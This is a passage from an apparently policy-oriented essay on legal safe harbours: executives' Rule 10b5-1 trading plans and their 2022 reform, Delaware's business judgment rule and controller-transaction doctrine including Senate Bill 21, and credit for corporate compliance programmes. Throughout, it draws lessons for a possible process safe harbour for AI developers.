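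### What happened to the share price

Researchers look for gaming by measuring abnormal returns, which are a share's gains or losses relative to a benchmark such as the whole market or other companies in the same industry. If a share does 3% worse than its benchmark after an executive sells, the executive has avoided a relative loss of 3%. One such sale could be luck, but a consistent pattern across thousands of sales suggests that executives had private information.

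Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that insiders who used pre-arranged trading plans tended to sell after their companies had done well and before they did badly. Their sales were better timed than those of colleagues without plans. A substantial proportion of a random sample of plans began shortly before bad news, and insiders tended to end plans early when better results were on the way. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated abnormal return after plan sales was about −6% over six months.

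Sen disputed this. In a sample of 203,184 insider sales between January 2003 and June 2006, 53,032 of them under plans, the average abnormal return in the 90 days after a plan sale was 0.72%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Returns after sales outside plans were similar. Sen argued that the earlier result came from an averaging method that gives a sale less weight if the share price then rises and more weight if it falls.

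Under many plans, the broker sells only when the share reaches a certain price, which can cause the problem. Suppose that two executives at different companies each plan to sell some shares at $50 and more at $55. Both sell at $50. One share then rises to $55, which triggers another sale, and stays there. The other falls to $45. The returns after the three sales are +10%, 0% and −10%, which average zero. But a researcher who first averages each executive's sales gets +5% for one and −10% for the other, for an overall average of −2.5%. The executives then appear to have sold before a fall, although neither had inside information.

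Sen's criticism is a good reason to doubt the size of the early estimates, but mechanical price triggers do not obviously explain later evidence. Larcker and colleagues studied 20,595 plans by 10,123 executives at 2,140 companies, covering $105.3bn of sales between January 2016 and May 2020. They measured returns from the first sale under each plan, so each plan counts once, which avoids the problem in the example. When executives waited less than 30 days after adopting a plan, the company's shares did 2.5% worse than its industry over the next six months. After a wait of 30 to 60 days they did 1.5% worse, and after longer waits the effect disappeared.

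1% of plans began selling on the day of adoption, about 14% within 30 days and 39% within 60. Almost half of all plans had only one sale. These single sales preceded price falls even when the executive had waited longer, and the fall averaged 4% for those with the shortest waits. Plans that began selling before the company announced that quarter's earnings preceded falls of 2% to 3%.

The typical gain was modest, since the median sale under a plan with a wait of less than 30 days was $573,000, and 2.5% of that is about $14,000. The average probably combines many innocent sales with a few very profitable ones. Larcker and colleagues caution that a well-timed sale does not prove that a particular executive broke the law.

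Fich, Parrino and Tran (2023), in *When and How Are Rule 10b5-1 Plans Used for Insider Stock Sales?*, assess the rule more favourably. They studied 13,930 sales by 1,629 chief executives between 2013 and 2020. Over the 40 trading days after a sale, the average abnormal return was −1.02% for sales under plans and −2.28% for other sales. So chief executives timed their planned sales, but less profitably than their unplanned ones. The difference vanished among the quarter of sales that were largest relative to the chief executive's wealth in the company, where they had the most to gain. For these sales, the abnormal return was −2.94% under plans and −2.92% outside them.

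Fich and colleagues also identified chief executives' trading routines and looked for gaps where a planned sale had probably not gone ahead. Relative to the market, share prices fell by 1.32% in the 20 trading days before the expected sale date and rose by 1.61% in the 20 trading days after it. A minimum price in the plan could explain why a sale did not happen after a fall, but it would not explain the later rise.

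### The 2022 amendments

The SEC adopted amendments in December 2022, and the new waiting period took effect the following February. When they adopt a plan, directors and officers must now also certify in writing that they have no inside information and are acting in good faith.

| Gap in the 2000 rule | Amended rule for directors and officers | Remaining opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| No wait before selling | Wait at least 90 days, and until two business days after the company files its results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan | Sell ahead of bad news that stays secret for longer than the wait |
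| Single-sale plans | One such plan in any 12 months | Use it for one large, well-timed sale |
| Overlapping plans | Generally banned | End one plan and start another after a new wait |
| Selective cancellation | Act in good faith throughout the plan; the company reports cancellations in its next quarterly or annual report | Cancel before good news and disclose it only later |
| Little disclosure | Mark each sale made under a plan and disclose when the plan began | Leave out the date, as about a fifth of reports of plan sales still do |

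The SEC had first proposed a 120-day wait. Business groups and lawyers objected even to 90 days. The National Association of Manufacturers said the law already prohibited executives from adopting a plan while they had inside information. The American Bar Association warned that a long wait would drive people with a legitimate need for cash to sell in other ways. The SEC acknowledged that if executives simply moved their trading outside plans, the benefits might be lost.

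The evidence from Larcker and colleagues suggests that a 90-day wait is reasonable for plans with several sales. It is a weaker remedy for single-sale plans, because executives using them avoided losses even after longer waits. The SEC still allows executives one single-sale plan a year.

### Whether the amendments worked

The amendments stopped most sales soon after a plan's adoption. Kim, Kim and Rajgopal (2025), in *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment*, examined 174,634 sales by directors and officers between 2021 and 2024, about half of them under plans. Where the adoption date was available, the share of plan sales within 90 days of adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%. Most of these sales moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption.

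Kim and colleagues also find that planned sales became less well timed. Abnormal returns after a plan sale rose by 1.9 percentage points over 30 days and by 6.3 points over 180 days, so executives were avoiding smaller losses. Executives also became less likely to sell under a plan before disappointing earnings. Plan trades moved the price less on the day of the sale, before the public knew who was selling. This suggests that executives were trading on less inside information, and that returns did not rise only because investors had become less suspicious of planned sales.

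*Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025) reports less encouraging results. The study linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates of the executives' plans. Before the reform, executives earned substantial abnormal returns from single-sale plans and from sales made soon after they adopted a plan. The reform closed these loopholes, but executives' abnormal returns did not fall.

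Both teams found that executives had made suspicious profits through the old loopholes and that the SEC had closed those loopholes. They disagree about whether executives gained less as a result. Divakaruni and colleagues suggest that some executives shifted their opportunistic trading to just within the new rule's limits. An executive who knows in January that a product will fail in June can adopt a plan, wait 90 days and still sell in April. The cluster of sales just after 90 days fits this explanation, but honest executives who waited only as long as required would also produce it.

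Executives may also have changed their behaviour before the reform, so a before-and-after comparison could understate its effect. Honigsberg and Jackson show that companies were under pressure to tighten their own policies from 2020. In November 2022, for example, the law firm Morrison & Foerster was advising clients to adopt waiting periods before the SEC required them.

Market conditions complicate the comparison further. The earlier period in Kim and colleagues' data includes most of the 2022 fall in share prices, while prices generally rose in the later one. Kim and colleagues got broadly similar results when they used other benchmarks. They also found that sales within plans had improved more than sales outside them. But that comparison would exaggerate the benefit if the worst offenders left their plans and kept trading outside them.

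There is some sign that executives moved trades outside the plans. Those who had previously sold within 90 days of adopting a plan cut their use of plans by 8.6 percentage points more than others did, and they continued to make well-timed sales outside plans. However, they did not make many more of these sales, so most of the trading they gave up seems to have stopped rather than moved. The amendments probably reduced abuse of the safe harbour, but it is unclear whether they reduced executives' total gains from inside information.

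Honigsberg and Jackson find Kim and colleagues' evidence of a reduction persuasive, but question how it came about. The SEC may have constrained executives directly, or it may have prompted companies to supervise them better. Either explanation would fit the fact that the improvement was concentrated in companies with weak controls, since those companies had the most quick sales to prevent and the most room to improve their supervision. Honigsberg and Jackson think both probably contributed. If so, copying the 90-day wait into another field without the years of pressure on companies might have a smaller effect.

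The evidence on the reform's drawbacks is also mixed. Kim and colleagues find that the share of insider sales made under plans fell from 52.5% to 50.3%, and that prices became somewhat less efficient at companies that had relied on short waits. Ye, Zeng and Zhang, summarising their study in *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), find no loss of efficiency across all companies whose insiders used plans. They also report that more companies began using plans after the reform, and that those that stopped had mostly been the opportunistic ones. The efficiency findings do not necessarily conflict, because Kim and colleagues measured price movements over seconds at the most affected companies.

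### The prosecution of Terren Peizer

Prosecutors first brought an insider trading case based entirely on these plans in 2023, against Terren Peizer, the founder and former chief executive of the healthcare company Ontrak. Peizer sold about $20m of Ontrak shares between May and August 2021. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the SEC alleged that he set up his second plan minutes after Ontrak's chief negotiator told him that a customer would probably end its contract. The customer did so six days later, and the shares fell by more than 44%.

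Peizer's lawyers argued that he had disclosed his plans to Ontrak and that the company's insider trading compliance officer had approved them (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). A jury convicted him anyway in June 2024. A year later a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, fined him $5.25m and ordered him to forfeit more than $12.7m.

President Trump pardoned Peizer in January 2026. In March the court dismissed the judgment and cancelled the forfeiture, according to Peizer's lawyers at King & Spalding (2026). In August the SEC moved to drop its separate civil case (Singh, 2026, *SEC drops insider trading suit against ex-healthcare executive pardoned by Trump*). The agency said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position in any other case.

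The conviction showed that prosecutors could defeat the defence even under the old rule, at least when they could prove almost to the minute what the executive knew. Dunshee (2026), in *Rule 10b5-1 Plans*, thinks the same facts are unlikely to recur now that officers must wait 90 days. Under the amended rule, Peizer would have lost the defence by selling too soon, whatever he knew when he adopted the plan. The government would still have had to prove that he had inside information when he sold.

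### Why the repair took 22 years

The SEC's head of enforcement said in March 2007 that the agency was looking hard at possible abuse of the plans. In 2012 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, petitioned the SEC for a mandatory waiting period. The Mercatus Center's *Some Challenges for Congress’s Proposed Reform of Insider Trading Plans* later observed that the SEC had known about strategic use of the plans for years without dealing with it.

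Pressure for change grew in 2020, when executives at Covid-19 vaccine makers sold large amounts of stock under pre-arranged plans around the time of their companies' trial results. That September, the SEC's chairman, Jay Clayton, called for a waiting period. Larcker and colleagues published their figures in January 2021, and in June Clayton's successor, Gary Gensler, spoke of "real cracks" in the system. The SEC proposed the amendments in December 2021 and adopted them a year later.

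Part of the delay was probably political. Executives gained directly from the loopholes, while the losses fell on investors who did not know who had sold them their shares. But the SEC also lacked good evidence, partly because it was destroying the forms that contained the data. Larcker and colleagues had to buy their data from a company that scanned the paper copies.

To detect an opportunistic plan, a researcher needs to know when the executive adopted it, when the sales took place and how the share price then moved. Sales and prices were already public, so the main gap was the adoption date. Estimates still depend heavily on the source of that date. Larcker and colleagues found that 58% of plan sales took place within 90 days of adoption, using forms on which the date was compulsory. Kim and colleagues found 31.1% for the period before the amendments, using dates that executives had disclosed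 voluntarily, though the two samples also cover different years and kinds of shares.

Cancellations are still the hardest form of gaming to study. Kim and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise after the cancellations that companies now disclose, but they could not tell whether the amendments had reduced the practice, because there is no comprehensive record of earlier cancellations.

An AI law could require developers to record when they adopted each safety step and what they knew at the time. Finding a measure of outcomes equivalent to the share price would be much harder. Many unsafe releases may cause no visible harm, catastrophes are too rare to average, and developers may be able to game tests used in place of real outcomes. Incident reports would be more useful, but researchers would need them from developers both inside and outside the safe harbour, just as they needed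 executives' unplanned sales for comparison.

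## Board decisions under Delaware law

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide many of the country's disputes between shareholders and directors. Long before the SEC wrote its safe harbours, these courts were judging directors by how they made a decision rather than by its outcome. Under their main doctrine, the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who cannot rebut the presumption loses, even if the decision was a disaster. According to RAM LLP's *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, courts applying the rule examine the board's decision-making process and may not second-guess independent directors who acted with due care.

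Lawyers often defend the rule by pointing to hindsight bias. A judge who knows that a new factory failed will tend to overestimate how foreseeable the failure was. Judges also have no particular skill in running companies, but they are better at finding out whether directors read the documents, asked questions or had a personal interest in the decision.

The rule also encourages directors to take risks. Suppose that a company can spend $100m developing a drug that has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $1bn. The expected revenue is $200m, so shareholders should want the company to try, especially if they own shares in many companies and can absorb a loss in one. But the drug will probably fail, and directors who had to pay for the failure themselves, while receiving only a small share of any gains, would turn the project down.

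### Smith v. Van Gorkom

The presumption has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that it did not protect the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company with more tax credits than it could use. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was approaching retirement and decided in September 1980 to look for a buyer. The finance director, Donald Romans, had roughly calculated whether the company's managers could buy it with borrowed money, and found that $50 a share would be very easy to finance and $60 very difficult. Van Gorkom settled on $55, asked one colleague to check whether a buyer could repay the loans at that price, and took the idea to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially.

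Pritzker agreed within days and demanded an answer by the evening of Sunday 21 September. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for that Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. He spoke for 20 minutes. The directors had no chance to study the merger agreement, and Van Gorkom did not tell them that he had proposed the price himself. Romans told the board that he considered $55 fair, but only just. A lawyer advised the directors that shareholders might sue if they refused the offer. They approved it after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement without reading it that evening, at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season.

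The sale did not look bad for shareholders. Trans Union's shares had been trading at about $38, so Pritzker was paying a premium of roughly 45%. The investment bank Salomon Brothers spent three months looking for a better offer and found only one serious candidate, which would not bid unless Trans Union first cancelled its agreement with Pritzker. Holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the sale and 7.25% against. The trial judge cleared the directors.

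The Supreme Court reversed that decision and found the directors grossly negligent. It said the premium proved little without an independent estimate of the company's value, since the directors believed the market had long undervalued the shares. The shareholders' vote did not excuse the board's failure either, because the board had not told the shareholders everything important. The court reached these conclusions before anyone had established that $55 was too low. The parties later settled for about $23.5m, and the directors' insurer and the Pritzker family paid nearly all of it.

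The directors had also invoked a Delaware statute that fully protects those who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. The court rejected this defence because Van Gorkom did not know the terms of the agreement he was describing, and Romans had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase, not what Trans Union was worth. A board could not rely blindly on a report about a different question. AI developers could make the same mistake, for example by treating a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests as evidence of what it could do if someone removed the refusals.

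### Liability waivers and fairness opinions

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors, and in 1986 Delaware's legislature allowed companies to waive directors' liability for damages for careless decisions. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) describes this change as a response to *Van Gorkom* and to a perceived crisis in liability insurance for directors and officers. The waiver covers even gross negligence, but not disloyalty or bad faith. An established company needs shareholder approval to add the waiver to its charter, and most large companies now have the waiver.

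The waiver protects directors more than a process safe harbour would, because they do not have to follow any steps to earn it. A director with a waiver faces little financial risk from repeating the Trans Union meeting. But courts can still block a careless deal before it closes, so directors who want a deal to close have a reason to document their care.

A common way to do that is to buy a fairness opinion, a letter in which an investment bank tells the board that a price is fair from a financial point of view. The court in *Van Gorkom* said that the law did not require one, and that a company's own managers were often better placed to gather the relevant information. Boards still routinely bought them, much as companies raising money under Rule 506(c) seem to have kept to the SEC's listed methods though they could use others.

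A fairness opinion at least requires someone to value the company, which nobody did at Trans Union. But a bank can call any price within a range fair and need not say whether the board could get more. Since Romans thought $55 was at the bottom of the range, a bank could probably have called Pritzker's offer fair. The directors would then have had a much better defence, but the shareholders would still have received $55. The bank advising on a deal also commonly earns much of its fee only if the deal closes, a conflict of interest similar to that of certifiers paid by the companies they certify.

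Fairness opinions probably do more to protect directors than to improve their decisions. They may prevent another sale as hasty as Trans Union's, but when boards buy them routinely, an opinion is weak evidence that the directors considered the price carefully.

### Buyouts by controlling shareholders

The business judgment rule assumes that directors have no personal stake in the decision. That assumption fails when a controlling shareholder, who can usually choose the board, buys out everyone else, because the controller wants a low price and the other shareholders want a high one. In 1983 the Delaware Supreme Court wrote, "There is no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware." It required the controller to prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the process and the price were fair, so good procedures were not enough without a fair outcome.

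Controllers could still benefit from good procedures. If a committee of independent directors approved the buyout, or most of the minority shareholders voted for it, a shareholder who sued had to prove that the deal was unfair. But a judge could rarely dismiss an entire-fairness case early, so the controller faced expensive litigation.

In 2001 Delaware courts began allowing controllers to avoid entire fairness review by buying out the minority in two steps. The controller first made a tender offer, which is an offer to buy shares directly from shareholders, and then completed the purchase through a short-form merger, which needs no shareholder vote. Courts applied the deferential business judgment rule to these buyouts unless the controller had coerced or misled the minority. They still reviewed ordinary mergers for entire fairness, even though the economic result was the same.

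Controllers took advantage of the difference, and minority shareholders received less. Restrepo and Subramanian (2015), in *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes*, studied 146 buyouts announced between 2001 and 2013. Before a 2005 decision involving Cox Communications, final offers exceeded first offers by 20% in mergers but by only 9% in tender offers. A controller that opened at $10 a share would pay about $12 in a merger and $10.90 in a tender offer. Premiums over the market price were also lower in tender offers.

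In the Cox case the judge, Leo Strine, proposed that courts defer to either kind of buyout only if both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders approved it. The proposal was not binding, but the gap between mergers and tender offers disappeared afterwards. The share of buyouts structured as tender offers fell from 30% to 20%, though the drop was only marginally significant. Strine had relied partly on earlier research by Subramanian, who had given evidence for the shareholders in the case. The episode suggests that judges can repair a process rule fairly quickly if someone measures its results. They took four years to respond to this loophole, while the SEC took 22 years to amend its rule on executives' trading plans.

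The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Strine's approach for mergers in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014). The controller must make the deal conditional on both approvals. The committee must be independent, free to choose its own advisers and to refuse the deal outright, and it must negotiate the price with due care. The minority's vote must be informed and uncoerced. These conditions are harder to game than a requirement to obtain a document, because a shareholder can challenge how well the committee did its work. A controller that meets them gets the protection of the business judgment rule and a good chance of early dismissal.

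Restrepo (2018), in *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, examined what happened after a lower court first approved this bargain in 2013. As the court had hoped, controllers began to make minority votes a normal part of these mergers. The votes neither raised the prices shareholders received nor significantly increased the number of failed deals. Restrepo suggests that the threat of an entire fairness lawsuit already protected shareholders well. If so, the two approvals replaced much of that threat without making shareholders measurably worse off. This is encouraging for process safe harbours, but the sample was small and controllers chose whether to use the procedures.

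There seems to be less potential for harm when conflicts of interest are weaker. Under a 2015 ruling, courts defer to the board on a takeover without a conflicted controller if informed, uncoerced shareholders approved it. *Barking Without Biting* (2024) examined domestic deals worth at least $100m between 2010 and 2018 and found that such rulings had only a limited effect on merger terms and investors' returns.

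Restrepo and Subramanian (2026) found, in *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative*, that the proportion of buyouts with a minority vote fell from about 80% to 45% after three court decisions in 2022 and 2023 unintentionally made such votes less attractive to controllers. So the procedure had not become a habit that controllers would keep up once the incentive weakened.

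### Match and Senate Bill 21

*M&F Worldwide* concerned buyouts, but controllers also deal with their companies in other ways, such as selling them assets. In *In re Match Group* (2024), minority shareholders of the dating-app company Match challenged its separation from its controller, IAC. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, they alleged that IAC had benefited at their expense, although a committee and a minority vote had both approved the separation. The Supreme Court held that the requirement for both approvals applied to any transaction that gave a controller a benefit other shareholders did not share. It also required every member of the committee to be independent.

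Delaware's legislature overrode much of this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, about five weeks after the bill was introduced. Supporters wanted to reduce litigation, and some companies had been moving their legal home to other states. Critics called the law a "billionaires bill", according to Spotlight Delaware.

| Rule | Steps required of the controller | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Court decisions, 1985–94 | Independent committee or minority vote | The shareholder has to prove unfairness |
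| *M&F Worldwide*, 2014 | Both, in a buyout | Business judgment rule |
| *Match*, 2024 | Both, in any conflicted transaction | Business judgment rule |
| Senate Bill 21, 2025 | Either one, or both if the controller is taking the company private | No damages or court order for breach of duty |

The details of the bill also favour controllers. Suppose a board appoints a committee of three directors it considers independent, and a court later finds that one is beholden to the controller. Under *Match*, the controller would lose the protection of the business judgment rule. Under Senate Bill 21, it keeps its safe harbour if the other two approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. The bill also presumes that a public company's directors are disinterested if the board has found them independent under stock exchange rules. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes no longer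 counts as a controller unless it has the right to choose most of the board. The bill also reduces shareholders' access to the internal records that might show a committee failed to do its job.

Shareholders filed three lawsuits challenging the law, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). In one, Thomas Rutledge alleged that Clearway Energy had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset linked to an Idaho wind project. A committee had approved a price of $107m, which rose to $117m by closing, and the minority shareholders had not voted on the deal. Rutledge argued that the legislature could neither take away the Delaware Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies for disloyalty nor apply the new safe harbours to past transactions.

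The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in February 2026. It accepted that the legislature could not remove the Court of Chancery's historic jurisdiction without providing an adequate remedy elsewhere. But the Court of Chancery could still hear these claims and decide whether a controller had met the conditions for protection. The justices concluded that the legislature had changed the substance of the law, as it had with the liability waiver after *Van Gorkom*. The law also applies to earlier transactions, except those in litigation by 17 February 2025.

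### How investors reacted

*The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) measured how investors reacted to the weaker procedures in Senate Bill 21 by comparing the shares of the 1,000 largest companies incorporated in Delaware with those of the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere in the United States. After the bill was announced, the Delaware companies' shares did 1.4% worse, a loss of about $700bn. Companies with a shareholder holding more than 15% of the votes did 1.5% worse than other Delaware companies. Those with dual-class shares, which often give founders extra votes, did 2.3% worse than those without. The earlier *Match* decision had caused little or no reaction, which suggests that investors did not see its stricter rule as a burden.

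In *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff, economists at the consultancy Charles River Associates, compared the returns of Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with those of the index's other members from SB21's introduction to its signing. The difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and dual-class companies did no worse than others. But they describe their analysis as simple, and did not adjust for differences in size, industry or exposure to market movements.

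Khoo and Tallarita's evidence is stronger because they used a larger sample and controlled for more differences between companies. The losses were also greatest where controllers had the most opportunity to exploit the new law. The $700bn figure should be treated with more caution because it assumes that one bill caused a small average difference, over a short period, across companies worth tens of trillions of dollars. Neither study can show whether controllers have since struck deals that are worse for other shareholders.

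Companies, at least, do not seem to have been put off. Delaware's governor said that the number of companies with their legal home in the state rose during 2025. But founders and managers have much more say than small shareholders over where a company incorporates, so a state competing for companies has a reason to favour them over those shareholders. States competing for AI developers may likewise be tempted to favour the developers over the people their models could injure, who may live elsewhere.

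### Consenting investors and injured strangers

Shareholders can protect themselves from a lax safe harbour by choosing which companies to invest in and selling if the rules change. Khoo and Tallarita found that actively managed funds reduced their exposure to Delaware companies after the announcement of Senate Bill 21, relative to funds that passively follow an index. Investors can also pay less for shares in a company whose controller might cheat them. *What Europe Can Learn from the Law Economics of Delaware SB 21* (2026) points out that this raises the company's cost of capital, so controllers bear some of the cost of looser rules. This is an imperfect check, because a controller who already owns the company may not need to raise more money. Restrepo and Subramanian also argue that weak protection in buyouts causes a lasting loss to society even if investors anticipate it.

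A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car or a patient poisoned with a toxin that a model helped to make has none of these protections. They may never have heard of the developer or agreed to its terms. They cannot sell their exposure to the risk, and gains elsewhere do not offset a serious injury as they may offset a loss on one share.

This weakens the argument from risk-taking. The drug project in the earlier example cost $100m and had an expected return of $200m. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of doing $3bn of harm to people outside the company, or $150m of expected harm. If the company does not have to pay for that harm, shareholders still expect to gain $100m, but society as a whole expects to lose $50m. A well-informed board acting loyally for its shareholders could still approve the project. Some AI models may also bring large public benefits that their developers cannot charge for,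 which is an argument for encouraging releases, but the people who benefit may not be the ones who get hurt.

Delaware's business judgment rule protects directors from claims that they failed their own company or its shareholders. If the company's product injures a stranger, the company cannot defeat that person's claim by showing that its board consulted experts and read the reports. A process safe harbour that protected an AI developer from strangers' claims would therefore go well beyond the rule for directors.

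The arguments from hindsight and expertise apply more readily to AI. A judge who knows that a model helped someone carry out an attack may exaggerate how obvious the danger was, and few judges could say which tests the developer should have run. But *M&F Worldwide* dealt with conflicts of interest by requiring both review by an independent committee and the consent of the people who would bear the loss. An AI developer could hire independent reviewers, but it could not hold a vote among everyone its model might injure. The closest equivalent would be consent from business customers. They can negotiate over risk, insure against it or choose another supplier, so their claims are easier to limit than those of strangers.

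## Corporate compliance programmes

Under American federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company forbade them. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for an illegal boycott of suppliers that a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, had joined against his managers' instructions. A compliance programme is the set of policies, training, checks and reporting channels that a company uses to prevent and detect such crimes. Having a programme is not a defence in the United States, but it can reduce the company's fine or lead prosecutors not to bring charges.

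### The 1991 sentencing guidelines

The US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judiciary, introduced credit for compliance programmes in 1991, when it first wrote guidelines for sentencing organisations. It hoped that the prospect of lower fines would lead companies to police themselves.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2024) lists seven main elements of an effective programme. A company must set standards and procedures, put senior people in charge under the board's oversight, and keep people with a history of misconduct out of positions of authority. It must train its staff, and it must audit itself and let employees report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation. It must reward compliance and punish violations, and it must repair the programme after a crime. The company should regularly assess its risks and adapt the programme to them. For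 example, a company that lets its sales staff set prices needs procedures against price-fixing.

Judges consider credit for a compliance programme only when sentencing a company for a crime, so the programme has already failed at least once. Under the guidelines, a programme can miss a crime and still be generally effective. But repeating similar misconduct counts against the company, as does ignoring normal industry practice.

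The fine starts from a base amount, usually the largest of three figures: the company's gain, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and a set sum for the offence. The judge then calculates a culpability score, starting at five points. An effective compliance programme takes off three points. Cooperating fully and accepting responsibility takes off two, or five if the company also reported the crime promptly and before the government was about to discover it. A senior manager's involvement can add as many as five. The table shows the result for a fraud with a base fine of $20m.

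| Company's position | Culpability score | Fine range |
|---|---|---|
| No programme and no other adjustment | 5 | $20m–$40m |
| Effective programme | 2 | $8m–$16m |
| Effective programme, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | $1m–$4m |
| No programme, but prompt self-reporting, cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 0 | $1m–$4m |
| No programme, and a senior executive took part at a company with 5,000 employees | 10 | $40m–$80m |

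A compliance programme alone cuts a company's fine by 60%, but a company without one gets a larger reduction if it reports itself. Unlike a safe harbour against civil claims, the credit for a programme does not reduce what the company owes its victims, and the court must order it to compensate them whenever practicable.

The Commission has also updated its figures more often than the SEC has updated its 1982 thresholds for private investors. It raised the amounts in the table of offences in 2015 and again from November 2026, when the lowest amount rose from $8,500 to $10,000 (the new figure is from PolicyRisk's *Sentencing Commission Refines Federal Punishment Rules for Clarity*).

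A company loses the credit if it learns of a crime and unreasonably delays reporting it. It usually also loses the credit if a senior manager took part in the crime, condoned it or wilfully ignored it. Since 2010, a company has been able to keep the credit despite a senior manager's involvement if the head of compliance reports directly to the board, the programme found the crime before outsiders did or were likely to, the company reported it promptly, and nobody running the programme was involved. A programme that exists only on paper is unlikely to meet these conditions, because it is unlikely to find a crime first. At companies with fewer than 200 employees, a senior manager's involvement creates only a rebuttable presumption that the programme was ineffective.

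### Eleven companies in thirty years

*The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's thirty-year review (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), reports that federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021. Only 11 received credit for an effective compliance programme. Judges applied the fine formula to just 2,421 of the organisations, partly because it does not cover environmental crimes and several other types of offence, but 11 is still less than 0.5% of that number. Such credit has remained rare. The Commission's yearly fact sheet, *Sentenced Organizations*, shows one effective programme among the 36 organisations to which judges applied the formula in 2025. The 2023 edition shows one among 45, and the 2024 edition mentions none among 31.

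One explanation is that the test is strict. The review found 398 organisations that had some kind of programme before sentencing. If judges applied the fine formula to about half of them, as they did to organisations in general, roughly one in 18 of those eligible received the credit. In 2021, for the first time, more than half of sentenced organisations had a programme, yet only 11 organisations received the credit in all thirty years.

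The rules on managers' involvement probably account for much of this. About 70% of sentenced organisations had fewer than 50 employees, and in a company that small the offender may well be the owner. Yet seven of the 11 successful organisations also had points added because people in authority had been involved in the offence or tolerated it, and none of the 11 had reported its own crime. Grilli and colleagues could not tell what the 11 programmes had done right, because the court records did not describe them in enough detail. Other companies can therefore learn very little from thirty years of sentencing about what an effective programme looks like.

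The other explanation is that companies with good programmes never reach sentencing, either because they prevent crimes or because prosecutors treat them leniently. Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking a programme may contribute to prosecution, since 89.6% of sentenced organisations had none. But the review has no comparison group. Most sentenced organisations were small, and many small companies that never break the law probably have no formal programme either.

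The figures also leave out deferred and non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors suspend or forgo charges in exchange for payments and reforms. According to Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell*, these agreements tend to go to bigger companies. Only 6.4% of sentenced organisations had 1,000 or more employees, so the companies most likely to have elaborate programmes are largely missing from the data. Good programmes may not explain their absence, since Public Citizen also found that 15% of the agreements with large corporations involved repeat offenders.

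Both explanations are probably partly right, the first mainly for small companies and the second for large ones. The number 11 is therefore poor evidence on whether compliance programmes prevent crime. It is better evidence that companies cannot count on a judge to reward them for having a programme, and that any reward is more likely to come from prosecutors.

### What prosecutors ask

Since 1999, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. Under the department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), prosecutors assess whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. According to the consultancy Forensic Risk Alliance, prosecutors were still using this guidance in 2026.

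Many of the questions are about how a company uses its compliance programme, rather than whether it has one. Prosecutors ask whether employees know about the reporting hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether the company has tested it by following a report from start to finish. They ask whether training changed anyone's behaviour. After a crime, they look for earlier audits or complaints that should have exposed it, and check whether the company disciplined the managers responsible. If a company uses AI, they ask what standard of human decision-making it measures the system against and how quickly it can detect and correct bad decisions. The Department of Justice describes these questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula". The lack of a fixed test makes the assessment harder to game, but it also means a company cannot know in advance that it will pass.

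A company can more predictably avoid charges through what it does after it discovers a crime. In March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted its first policy for all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Unless there are aggravating circumstances, prosecutors will not charge a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem in good time. Such a company also avoids penalties and an outside monitor, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Fixing the problem includes finding its root cause and putting an effective compliance programme in place, according to Paul, Weiss. Within days, prosecutors applied the policy in a bribery case and declined to charge Balt, a French medical device company, though they indicted two individuals (Adamson).

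The policy gives companies a strong reason to report crimes but less reason to build a good compliance programme beforehand, except that a programme helps them find crimes to report. A company that has an excellent programme but decides not to disclose a crime may be treated more harshly than a careless company that discloses one immediately.

Prosecutors' priorities can also change for reasons unrelated to compliance. Under an October 2026 memo, prosecutors are to give great weight to whether a corporate fraud involves government programmes, national security or immigration offences, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*.

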